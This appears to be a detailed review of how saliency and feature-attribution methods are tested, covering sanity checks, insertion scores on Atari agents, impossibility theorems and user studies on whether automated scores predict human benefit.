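Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a map of what a network has learned should change once the learning is gone. Their main test has four steps:

1. Make a saliency map with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and make the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, make another map, and continue until every layer is random.
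4. Measure how much each new map resembles the original.

If a network's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, its gradient map is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the map. An edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture, gives the same result whatever the network's weights are. Adebayo and colleagues found that these outlines look strikingly like some saliency maps.

Plain gradient maps passed the test. Guided backpropagation, a variant that sets negative slopes to zero on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same map when the whole network was random as when it was trained. It would therefore not help someone find out what a particular network had learned.

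In maps that multiply each pixel's gradient by its brightness, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, although the pattern of positive and negative scores had disappeared almost at once. Someone judging by eye could easily have thought the maps still explained the network. This is a reason to be wary of design choices made by eye, such as Greydanus and colleagues' use of logits because the maps looked sharper.

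Adebayo and colleagues recommend rejecting a method that fails the test, at least for tasks that depend on what the network learned. Passing shows much less, because a program that seeded a random number generator with the network's weights and coloured the pixels at random would pass easily.

Whether a saliency method fails may depend on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the right answer, and reports that guided backpropagation passed this version. In a photograph of a single bird, a trained network and a random one may both respond mostly to the bird, so similar maps aren't necessarily a fault in the saliency method. Atari screens could cause the same problem, since the untrained networks studied by Guo and colleagues responded to many of the objects people look at.

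### Uncovering the screen in order of saliency

The insertion test starts with a completely covered input. The program uncovers the most salient pixels first, feeds each partly covered input to the network, and records the output for the action or class that the map explains. If the map correctly marks the pixels that matter to the network's output, that output should rise early. The score is the area under the insertion curve, which plots the output against the share of the input uncovered.

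For example, divide a frame into four patches and scale the agent's output to be 0 when the frame is covered and 1 when it is fully visible. Two maps rank the patches differently:

| Patches uncovered | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Map B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.375 |

Each step covers a quarter of the horizontal axis, so the area under each curve is the average of the midpoints between neighbouring outputs. For map A this is (0.3 + 0.7 + 0.85 + 0.95) / 4 = 0.70, and for map B it is (0.05 + 0.2 + 0.45 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.375. Both curves end at 1.0 because the agent eventually sees the same frame. Map A scores higher only because it puts the influential patches first.

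For deletion, the program instead covers the most salient pixels first. The output should fall quickly, so a smaller area under its curve is better. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) credits both scores to the paper that introduced RISE, one of the saliency methods in the Atari benchmark.

Huber and colleagues left out deletion because it is too similar to the way perturbation maps are made. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) describes a related "faithfulness" score that alters one pixel at a time and correlates the change in output with the pixel's saliency. A map made by blacking out single pixels would correlate perfectly if the test also blacked them out, because the test would repeat the calculation that produced the map.

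### Five methods on four Atari games

Huber and colleagues trained DQN agents on Ms. Pac-Man (which they call Pac-Man), Breakout, Space Invaders and Frostbite. The agents played Breakout and Space Invaders very well and the other two games badly. For 1,000 states of each game, the researchers compared five ways of making a map:

- *Occlusion Sensitivity* slides a small black or grey square across the screen and records how far the chosen action's Q-value falls. This is the measure Iyer and colleagues used, with squares instead of objects.
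- *Noise Sensitivity* is their name for the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, applied here to the Q-values of all the actions.
- *SARFA* has no fixed way of altering the input, so they tried it with both black and blurred circles.
- *RISE* covers the screen with many random masks. A pixel scores highly if the Q-value tends to be high when the pixel is visible.
- *LIME* groups similar neighbouring pixels, blacks out different combinations of groups, and fits a simple model to the results. They used three ways of grouping the pixels.

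Each agent sees frames of 84 by 84 pixels. The insertion test uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame, so it took 84 steps. The researchers filled the hidden pixels with black in one version of the test and with random brightness in the other. They also scored maps made of random numbers as a baseline.

The choice of which output to track matters because a Q-value combines the value of the state with how good the action is relative to the others. Suppose the Q-values of four actions are 50, 49, 49 and 48, and uncovering the score display adds 10 to each. The chosen action's Q-value rises from 50 to 60, but the agent has no new reason to prefer that action.

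They therefore ran the test once with the Q-value and once with an advantage, which they calculated as the Q-value minus the plain average of the Q-values of all actions. In this example, the advantage is 50 − 49 = 1 before and after. The usual advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), would always be zero here, because a DQN agent's state value is the Q-value of the action it chooses.

Q-values ranged from about 1 to about 50 across Pac-Man states, so the researchers divided each insertion curve by the Q-value of the full frame. They left the advantages unscaled. In each case, they chose the option with the lowest standard deviation across states. This criterion is doubtful because dividing every score by ten would cut the standard deviation by a factor of ten without making the test more reliable.

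### SARFA's place in the ranking

The table gives the average areas under the insertion curve with black fill. Occlusion Sensitivity and SARFA also used black to make their maps. The LIME column lists its three versions.

| Game and output | Occlusion | Noise | SARFA | RISE | LIME | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, Q-value | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.83, 2.49, 2.47 | 0.53 |
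| Breakout, Q-value | 3.16 | 3.04 | 1.97 | 3.39 | 7.48, 5.80, 6.12 | 2.13 |
| Frostbite, Q-value | 5.65 | 0.58 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 2.71, 5.12, 3.25 | 0.51 |
| Space Invaders, Q-value | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.02, 1.08, 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Pac-Man, advantage | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.64, 0.94, 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Breakout, advantage | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.24, 0.24, 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Frostbite, advantage | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.26, 0.28, 0.26 | 0.16 |
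| Space Invaders, advantage | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.24, 0.25, 0.29 | 0.13 |

SARFA had the highest advantage score in three games and came second to one version of LIME in Breakout. On Q-values, it ranked last or second to last in every game, while Occlusion Sensitivity and LIME took the top places.

None of the SARFA maps for Pac-Man that Huber and colleagues examined marked the score display, although all the other methods frequently highlighted it. The score is a good indicator of how the game is going, but a player doesn't need it to choose the next move, so its absence from the maps fits the specificity that Puri and colleagues wanted from SARFA.

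This is the best evidence so far that SARFA reflects how an agent chooses its actions. But it comes from Atari networks, and we can infer little from it about SARFA's maps of a search engine like Stockfish.

### The fill can reverse the result

SARFA's lead depended on the fill. The next table gives its advantage scores when it made maps with black circles and with blurred ones.

| Game | Fill in the test | SARFA, black | SARFA, blur | Random map |
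|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | Black | 1.70 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Pac-Man | Random | −0.74 | 1.12 | −0.22 |
| Breakout | Black | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Breakout | Random | −0.92 | −0.40 | −0.76 |
| Frostbite | Black | 1.22 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Frostbite | Random | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Space Invaders | Black | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Space Invaders | Random | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.89 |

With random fill, SARFA's black version scored below a random map in all four games, although the gaps in Breakout and Space Invaders are small compared with the variation between states. The blurred version scored above the random map in every game under both fills. Huber and colleagues write that with black fill it fell to about the random map's level, but this understates its lead, particularly in Space Invaders.

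Occlusion Sensitivity's scores changed even more. On Pac-Man Q-values, the method scored 3.08 with black fill and 0.54 with random fill when it used black squares, and 0.32 and 2.98 when it used grey squares. Grey squares may score higher with random fill because random brightness averages to a middle grey.

RISE was the least sensitive to the fill, but it did considerably worse than SARFA or Occlusion Sensitivity did when their settings suited the test. With random fill, RISE had the highest Q-value score of the original methods in three games, but in one of them, Frostbite, it scored 0.92, compared with 0.88 for a random map.

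Huber and colleagues conclude that the choice of method should depend on whether the question is about the value of the state or the choice of action, and on which kind of perturbation is meaningful in the game. Pac-Man has a black background, so blacking out a ghost is much like deleting it. To test which objects' presence mattered, they suggest SARFA with black circles for the choice of action and Occlusion Sensitivity with black squares for the state's value.

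### Repairing the blur method

Huber and colleagues also ran the randomisation test on all five methods. They compared the maps by the ranking of their pixels, their local structure and the directions of their edges. They treated a map with all its signs reversed as similar to the original, so that a change of sign alone wouldn't count as a difference.

Most of the maps changed about as much as the best gradient maps in the study by Adebayo and colleagues. LIME's maps kept similar edges, but probably only because LIME drew the same groups of pixels each time, regardless of the network.

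Noise Sensitivity was the more serious exception. Its maps changed little when the output layer became random, even though that layer turns the network's internal signals into Q-values. Using black circles instead of blurred ones barely helped. Replacing the sum over all actions with the change in the chosen action's Q-value made the maps much more dependent on the output layer.

A short calculation shows why. In a standard DQN, the last layer forms each Q-value as a weighted sum of the signals below it. If blurring a patch changes those signals by Δh, the Q-values change by WΔh, where W is the table of output weights. Noise Sensitivity scores the patch as ½‖WΔh‖². For k actions and independent random weights with mean zero and variance σ², the average score is

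½kσ²‖Δh‖²

A patch that disturbs the lower layers twice as much will, on average, score four times as high, whatever the random weights are. The map therefore mostly shows where blurring disturbs the lower layers. The change in a single Q-value depends more on whether the disturbance aligns with that action's weights, and new weights change that alignment.

Huber and colleagues also think the original formula responds to a general change across the outputs. They present the result as the first computational evidence for Puri and colleagues' criticism that the method takes all the actions into account. The repaired formula still combines the value of the state with the merit of the action, so passing the randomisation test doesn't make it a good explanation of why the agent chose one action over another. Huber and colleagues' insertion results cover only the original formula.

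### How far to trust an insertion score

Halfway through an insertion test, the agent sees scattered patches of a game surrounded by black or random pixels, which never happens in training. The insertion score is the area under a curve of Q-values, each divided by the full frame's Q-value in the same state. Occlusion Sensitivity scored 5.65 on Frostbite. If the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, the partly covered frames averaged more than five times the full frame's Q-value. Some agents even gave a fully covered screen a higher Q-value than the real one.

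A map can therefore score well by highlighting pixels that make the network greatly overestimate how well the agent will do. A high score shows that these pixels affect the network, but it may reveal little about how the agent uses them in a normal game.

*Poly-CAM* (2022), a paper on maps for image classifiers, warns of the same problem and recommends starting from a blurred picture. It also calls visual assessment the "golden standard" for comparing saliency methods, which is hard to accept because Adebayo and colleagues found that maps of randomised networks can look convincing.

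Another response is to retrain the network on altered pictures so that they are no longer unfamiliar. Tomsett and colleagues describe a test called ROAR, which removes the most salient pixels from the training pictures and trains a new network on what is left. The test takes a lot of computation and cannot assess individual maps. For a game, it would also mean training a new agent, which might learn to play differently and so not show what the original agent relied on.

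Huber and colleagues tuned each method on the insertion score. They tried 4,918 combinations of settings on ten states from the same stream of play they used for the final comparison, and kept the best settings that took no more than three seconds per map. Ten states out of 1,000 can't have inflated the final averages much, but a method tuned on insertion may do less well on another test of fidelity. The time limit excluded SARFA's best setting, a radius of one pixel, which took 12 seconds.

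The researchers tuned some methods much more than others. They tried 10 settings for Noise Sensitivity, 20 for SARFA, 40 for Occlusion Sensitivity and more than 4,800 for RISE and LIME combined. SARFA and Occlusion Sensitivity did well with few settings, so extra tuning does not explain their results. Choosing settings by insertion score is still better than adjusting a map until it looks right, which was the usual practice.

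An independent check would need an agent known to depend on a particular part of its input. Huber and colleagues write that it isn't obvious how to create such a dependence in reinforcement learning, since there is no labelled dataset to alter. Greydanus and colleagues' agents with hint pixels avoid this problem because they were trained to predict an expert's move. Running the insertion test on such agents would show whether the highest-scoring maps also highlight the hint pixels.

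A good average may also hide an unreliable score for individual maps. Tomsett and colleagues tested this with a network that classified small photographs. They borrowed a statistic from psychological testing, Krippendorff's α, to measure whether a score ranks saliency methods in the same order from one image to the next:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An α of 1 means the ranking is the same for every image, and an α of 0 means the rankings agree no better than chance. They found that saliency scores could be unreliable in this sense. They also found that the results could change significantly depending on whether pixels were replaced with the average colour or with random colours, and that different scores did not seem to measure the same thing. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) uses two of their reliability tests and makes the point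 that a score can't be valid unless it is reliable.

Huber and colleagues give no α for their Atari scores, and some of those scores vary widely. For Occlusion Sensitivity on Pac-Man Q-values, the standard deviation of 3.2 exceeds the average of 3.08. Averages over 1,000 states are suitable for choosing a method, but an engineer studying one frame needs to know whether that frame's map is right.

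### Later tests on agents

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares saliency on the same frames throughout training. This is similar to a randomisation test, except that learning changes the weights. The researchers accept that saliency alone can't establish that an agent uses a feature, so they also tested behaviour.

They extended this beyond games to simulated people with muscles, who receive both vision and information about their body position. The saliency profiles helped them diagnose agents that had overfitted to redundant sensory channels. The study used saliency to investigate agents, not to rank saliency methods by fidelity, so it doesn't update the Atari benchmark. The repair test that Rachum and colleagues proposed in 2026 would rank methods, but by how useful they are for fixing an agent.

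### What the impossibility theorem covers

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit that better tuning can't remove. Their theorem applies to methods with two properties:

- *Completeness*: the scores of all the features add up to the model's output for this input minus its average output over a set of baseline inputs, such as a black screen.
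- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, has both properties. So does integrated gradients, which adds up slopes along a path from the baseline to the input.

Suppose a user wants to know whether small changes in one feature affect the output. Sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of detecting an effect when there is one, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of reporting no effect when there is none. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any rule based only on the scores from such a method,

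specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Flipping a coin also achieves a total of 1, so the scores guarantee nothing better than guessing.

The theorem makes two main assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and that some of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about. The second is that the family of possible models includes ones that follow any chosen pattern near the input and straight lines further away. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

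An example with one pixel illustrates the proof. The pixel's brightness is 0.8, its baseline is 0, and no other pixel affects the Q-value. One agent's Q-value is 5 at every brightness. Another agent's Q-value is also 5 at 0.8 and at 0, but it changes steeply on either side of 0.8. Completeness requires the pixel's score to equal the Q-value at 0.8 minus the Q-value at the baseline, which is 5 − 5 = 0 for both agents, so we can't tell from the score which agent responds to small changes in brightness.

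This is a worst case, and trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and asked similar questions about them. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing almost everywhere. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but they also performed close to guessing on images.

Bilodeau and colleagues don't discuss game-playing agents, but their proof doesn't depend on what the output represents, so it should apply to integrated gradients or SHAP maps of an Atari network's Q-values. As stated, it doesn't cover Occlusion Sensitivity, Noise Sensitivity or SARFA, because these methods aren't complete. For instance, the removal scores for the two knights guarding one square add up to zero, although losing both would ruin the move. Bilodeau and colleagues write that a theory of when perturbation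 methods are reliable has remained elusive.

These methods can still fail, even though the theorem doesn't cover them. Blacking out the pixel in the example leaves both agents' Q-values at 5, so Occlusion Sensitivity gives it a score of zero for both. The proof uses completeness only for models in which each feature acts separately, and removal scores satisfy it in those models. The argument therefore seems to extend to methods that replace one feature at a time with a fixed value, although Bilodeau and colleagues don't claim this. SARFA would also give the pixel zero for both agents if blacking it out left every action's Q-value unchanged.

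Chess pieces break the assumption of continuous change because a piece is either on the board or not. Users usually want to know what would happen without the piece, and removing it answers that directly. A Shapley value may not, since each of the two knights gets ½, which could wrongly suggest that removing one would weaken the move.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model on enough altered inputs to find out. Suppose the output changes no faster than the input, and the user wants to detect a change of 0.01 when a feature varies by up to 0.05. By their formula, each random trial has at least a 40% chance of finding it, so five trials have at least a 92% chance. When ten features vary together, the same certainty takes roughly 20,000 trials. Editing the game and watching what the agent does follows the same principle, with far fewer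 and better-chosen changes.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes another limit, which arises when features carry nearly the same information. Equally good models can then rely on different features, so no complete ranking can be both faithful to each model and stable across all of them. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so one trained agent might use the paddle while another uses the ball. Faithful maps of the two agents should differ, and an engineer debugging one of them would want that agent's map, even if the map would change after retraining.

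## Whether automated scores predict benefit to people

Huber and colleagues recommend computed scores as an easy way to collect preliminary data before recruiting people for a user study. Using a score instead of a user study would require evidence that methods with higher scores also help people more on the task in question.

The obvious check is to take many saliency methods, measure both the score and people's performance for each, and correlate the two. If both quantities follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the chance that the higher-scoring of two methods is also the more helpful one is

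½ + arcsin(r) / π

The chance that the better-scoring of two methods also helps people more depends on the correlation r between score and benefit. It is 50% when r = 0, 67% when r = 0.5 and 80% when r = 0.8. Even with a strong correlation, researchers who relied on the score would therefore choose the worse method a fifth of the time. A score might be good enough for discarding the worst methods but not for choosing between two good ones.

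No known study of game-playing agents directly tests whether automated scores predict how much saliency maps help people. Huber and colleagues scored five methods on Atari games but did not show the maps to people, and Towers and colleagues tested SARFA with people but computed no scores. Puri and colleagues measured both agreement with expert marks and puzzle solving for the same three methods. SARFA came first on both, but a score unrelated to benefit would still rank the most helpful of three methods first a third of the time. The direct tests come from older work on image classifiers, where people judge photographs and no sequence of actions is involved.

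### Does a map that covers the object help people?

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 members of the public to decide whether a classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a map from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients in a late layer of the network, or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the classifier's prediction. Another group saw a map from a program that highlights the most noticeable object without using the classifier. The last group saw three similar photographs from the training set.

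A third of the photographs had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and the researchers had altered the rest to fool the classifier. The table gives people's average accuracy on two sets of photographs, general objects (ImageNet) and dog breeds.

| Extra information | General objects | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
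| Noticeable-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

People were about as accurate with the map that ignored the classifier as with Grad-CAM on both sets. Accuracy with Extremal Perturbation was the highest of the three maps on general objects, though the differences there were not significant. It was the lowest on dogs, where users of Extremal Perturbation did significantly worse than people with no map.

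Nguyen and colleagues then checked three common scores. All three measure plausibility, because they compare a map with a box that a person has drawn around the object. The first is whether the map's brightest point falls inside the box. The second is the area shared by the box and the map's bright region, divided by the total area they cover. The third is whether this ratio exceeds one half.

For Grad-CAM on general objects, the correlations between these scores and people's accuracy were 0.21, 0.22 and 0.15. In every other case, they were between −0.12 and 0.07. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the scores correlate poorly with how well people and the classifier perform together.

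That is a fair description of the numbers, but they don't show which method to choose. Each correlation is calculated across 150 photographs within a single method, so it shows whether people did better on photographs with higher-scoring maps, but not whether a method with a higher average score helps people more.

The measured correlations are probably also lower than the true ones. About two people saw each photograph with each kind of map, so a photograph's accuracy score is the average of roughly two yes-or-no answers. If true accuracy averaged 80% and varied between photographs with a standard deviation of 20 points, the noise from having only two answers would reduce a correlation of 0.35 to about 0.22.

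Nguyen and colleagues also used only photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, so the right answer was always to accept the label. A map that persuaded people to accept every label would look helpful on these photographs, even though it would also lead people to accept the classifier's mistakes on others.

### Fidelity scores and learning to predict a classifier

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) compared six methods on a task that comes closer to testing whether people understand the model. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs. They saw maps only while studying, so they couldn't read the answer off a map during the test.

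The experiment had 1,150 participants, with about 30 in each group after exclusions. One group saw no maps, and another saw a placebo, a map of visually striking areas that did not depend on the classifier. Colin and colleagues divided each group's accuracy by that of the group without maps, so a utility of 1.34 means 34% more correct predictions.

| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaf families | Fox species |
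|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The husky classifier relied on the background, such as snow, and Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad all helped people discover this. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly with leaves. No method helped with the two fox species, which the classifier often confused.

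Colin and colleagues plotted utility against a fidelity score based on deletion, the reverse of the insertion test. They found no useful relation, and if anything, methods with higher fidelity helped people less. Insertion and a third fidelity score predicted utility no better. Colin and colleagues called these results "rather alarming" because researchers use such scores to decide which methods are improving.

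The evidence is weaker than one would expect from the number of participants, because it comes mostly from the six methods in the husky task. None of the fox results differs reliably from no benefit, and the leaf results cover a narrow range. With six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. An almost perfect relation between deletion scores and utility is therefore unlikely, but a moderate positive one could easily have gone undetected.

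The table also shows that the methods rank differently on different tasks. Across the six methods, utility on the husky task correlates at only about 0.18 with utility on the leaves task. The plain gradient tied for last on the husky task and for first on the leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that its speckled maps suit fine details, such as leaf veins, but make a broad patch of background hard to see. A score would have to take the task into account to predict both results.

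One computed quantity did correlate with utility. Colin and colleagues cut out the regions that each method highlighted and used a separate network to measure how similar the regions from the two classes looked. Maps helped less when the regions looked more alike. The correlation between this similarity and utility, calculated from their printed values, is −0.97 for huskies and wolves, −0.62 for leaves, −0.31 for foxes, and about −0.75 over all 18 combinations of method and task.

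Colin and colleagues' explanation is that a map shows which part of an image the classifier uses, but not which property of that part. If the map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, people still don't know which property of the ears matters. The Pong agent that followed its opponent's paddle poses the same problem. However, Colin and colleagues turned to similarity after fidelity and visual complexity had failed to explain the results, and they tested it on the same data. Similarity needs to be tested in a new experiment before anyone uses it to choose between maps.

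### A larger set of scores, with contradictory results

The preregistered study *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) tested more automated scores on fewer methods. Its 166 participants, all graduates in information or communication technology, each saw maps from Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. They estimated what percentage of photographs in each of 12 classes a classifier labels correctly. Their estimates were off by an average of 18.1 percentage points with Grad-CAM, 20.3 with guided backpropagation and 21.3 with LIME. Ratings of trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups.

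Guided backpropagation had the best value on four of the seven automated scores, but people were more accurate with Grad-CAM. None of the seven scores ranked the three methods in the same order as people's accuracy. Seven random rankings would produce only about one match on average, so the lack of a match is weak evidence against the scores. The study also had no group without maps, so it can't show whether any of the methods helped.

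Kares and colleagues then tested within each group whether people made better estimates for the classes whose maps scored well. Of 21 tests, 12 were statistically significant, but only five of those were in the expected direction. Better deletion scores were associated with better estimates for two of the methods, unlike in the study by Colin and colleagues. Better localisation scores, which measure the share of a map's total brightness inside a box around the object, were also associated with better estimates. This partly reverses the earlier result of Nguyen and colleagues. For LIME, better insertion scores were associated with worse estimates.

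These significance tests overstate the evidence. Each score took only 12 values per group, one for each class, and the statistical model allowed for differences between participants but not between classes. If one class was easy to judge for an unrelated reason, the answers of some fifty people would shift together, and the shift would look like an effect of the score. This could produce significant results in both directions.

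Kares and colleagues may also have misinterpreted their "sparseness" score. They take a lower value to mean a more concise map, which makes Grad-CAM's maps the most concise and guided backpropagation's the least. Their entropy score gives the opposite order. Researchers often calculate sparseness with the Gini index, on which a *higher* value means a more concentrated map. If Kares and colleagues did so too, both scores rank the maps in the same order, and two of the seven unexpected results would be expected.

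Kares and colleagues conclude that automated scores complement user studies but cannot replace them. Their data support that caution but don't show that the scores are useless. There is no known 2026 replication of these three studies.

### Training a model to take the participant's place

Most scores measure properties of the map without reference to the task. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues start from the task. They train a simulated user, a machine-learning model that receives the same information as a participant and learns to give the right answer. They train one model for each kind of explanation, then compare the models' accuracy on new examples. An explanation that raises accuracy must contain information relevant to the task.

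Chen and colleagues compared simulated users with people on three tasks that used tables of data rather than pictures. In the first, users predicted a model's output. In the second, they judged whether the output would rise if one input increased. In the third, they judged whether someone had filled in missing ages with the average age in the training data. The human results for the first task came from an earlier study by Hase and Bansal. For each of the other two, Chen and colleagues recruited 80 people, 20 for each kind of explanation or baseline.

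The next table shows accuracy with explanations minus accuracy without them. Anchors gives a rule instead of scoring each input, and a GAM (generalised additive model) adds up a separate contribution from each input.

| Task | Explanation | Gain for simulated users, points | Gain for people, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 11.3 | 11.2 |
| Predict the output | Anchors | 5.0 | 5.1 |
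| Predict the effect of a change | LIME | 39.4 | 20.8 |
| Predict the effect of a change | SHAP | 4.6 | −7.2 |
| Predict the effect of a change | GAM | 3.2 | −2.9 |
| Find the data fault | SHAP | 32.7 | 26.7 |
| Find the data fault | GAM | 32.7 | 23.7 |
| Find the data fault | LIME | 8.6 | 7.3 |

The correlation between the two columns is about 0.91, much stronger than any reported for fidelity or localisation. However, it is calculated from eight pairs across three tasks, and a few very large gains account for much of it. Still, the simulated users correctly predicted that LIME would be the best of three explanations for one task and the worst for another. A fixed ranking of methods could not have predicted both results.

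Simulated users were less informative about small differences. In the second task, they did slightly better with SHAP and GAMs than with no explanation. People did slightly worse with both, but neither of those drops was significant. Chen and colleagues warn that small gaps between simulated users may not carry over to people, and that a simulated user's raw accuracy is not an estimate of a person's.

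Simulated users are also poor at detecting when an explanation is harmful. With enough labelled examples, a simulated user learns to ignore an explanation that contains nothing useful, but people may keep trusting it. Chess players apparently did so when Greydanus and colleagues' maps drew their attention to irrelevant pieces.

Hints cause the opposite error, because a simulated user uses any clue to the answer, even one that explains nothing. This may partly explain LIME's perfect result on the first task, since LIME fits its scores to the output that the user has to predict. A chess map that reliably highlighted the moving piece would score highly for the same reason.

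*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) applied the approach to fraud detection. Simulated users did no better with any of three explanation methods than without explanations, which agrees with an earlier user study. This agreement is only modest support for the approach, because a simulation too crude to detect any benefit would have given the same result.

Language models could replace study participants without special training. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, mentions early attempts to simulate people's written responses with them, which produced "surprisingly anthropomorphic answers". It nevertheless considers simulation an unrealistic replacement for human evaluation, partly because cognitive biases affect people's decisions. A model could also sound human without making the same mistakes as people. Parfenova's chess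 experiments suggest that explanations borrowed from other puzzles can mislead a model, so models might detect some harmful explanations. However, the study did not compare the model's errors with those of players.

For chess saliency maps, the simulated user would also need a suitable level of skill. A program that solves every puzzle from the board alone can't improve with a map. A model trained to choose moves like club players would be more suitable, but its predictions would still need to be checked against real players.

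### What a validating study in chess would need

In the smaller version of Puri and colleagues' study, players without a map solved about 57% of the puzzles. Suppose a good map raises this to 67%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent answers needed in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.57 × 0.43 + 0.67 × 0.33) / 0.10² ≈ 366

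This is nearly ten times the 37 or 38 answers per condition that an even split of the smaller study would provide. It is still too few if each player gives several answers. If each player attempts 15 puzzles in one condition, and two answers from the same player have a correlation of 0.1, the number of answers needed grows by a factor of 1 + 14 × 0.1 = 2.4, to about 878 answers, or 59 players, per condition.

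These numbers are enough to compare one map with no map. Validating a score also requires many kinds of map, because each kind supplies only one point for the correlation. By a standard calculation, a study needs 10 kinds of map for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.8, and 29 kinds if the true correlation is 0.5.

Errors in measuring the players' accuracy raise these numbers. With 59 players per condition, the standard error of each accuracy is about 2.6 points. If the true accuracies vary between maps with a standard deviation of 5 points, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as about 0.71. The study would then need 13 kinds of map and a group that sees no map, which makes 14 × 59 = 826 players. Colin and colleagues recruited more people than that, but they used crowd workers who didn't need to play chess.

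If every player instead saw a balanced mixture of conditions, about 366 answers per condition would be enough, or 342 players in all, but players who have seen several useless maps may stop trusting the good ones. Separate groups avoid this and match how someone would use a single method in practice. Either design should use the same large set of puzzles in every condition, because a map may help with pins but not with forks.

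The maps tested should range from very good to useless. Several could come from existing methods, and more from running one method with different settings, such as SARFA with the Q-values in different units. Placebo maps, such as random maps and maps that highlight only the moving piece, would cover the low end of the range. The moving-piece map would also show whether a score is higher for maps that hint at the move.

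Placebos can also make a worthless score look good. Suppose ten real maps have a mean score of 0.70 (standard deviation 0.05), and players who see them solve an average of 67% of the puzzles (standard deviation 3 points). Within these ten, score and accuracy are uncorrelated. Adding three placebos, each with a score of 0.20 and an accuracy of 57%, raises the correlation to about 0.83, although the score still doesn't predict which real maps help players more. The researchers should therefore report the correlation with and without the placebos, and include enough real methods to make the second figure informative.

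Researchers should also fix the analysis before collecting data, including which score they are testing, its settings, the measure of human performance and the rules for excluding players. Running 21 independent tests at the 5% level would produce about one significant result by chance alone. Preregistration also makes failed predictions visible. Kares and colleagues had predicted that guided backpropagation would do best with users, but they replaced this prediction with open questions in the paper and disclosed it in a footnote.

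A score that predicts benefit for one set of methods would still need testing on others, particularly once researchers began tuning maps to raise it. The score may predict benefit among maps designed without it in mind, but stop doing so when a program searches thousands of settings for the highest value. In chess, for example, highlighting the moving and captured pieces in every puzzle would easily raise a score based on expert marks. Researchers would need another user study to find out whether the tuned maps helped players more.
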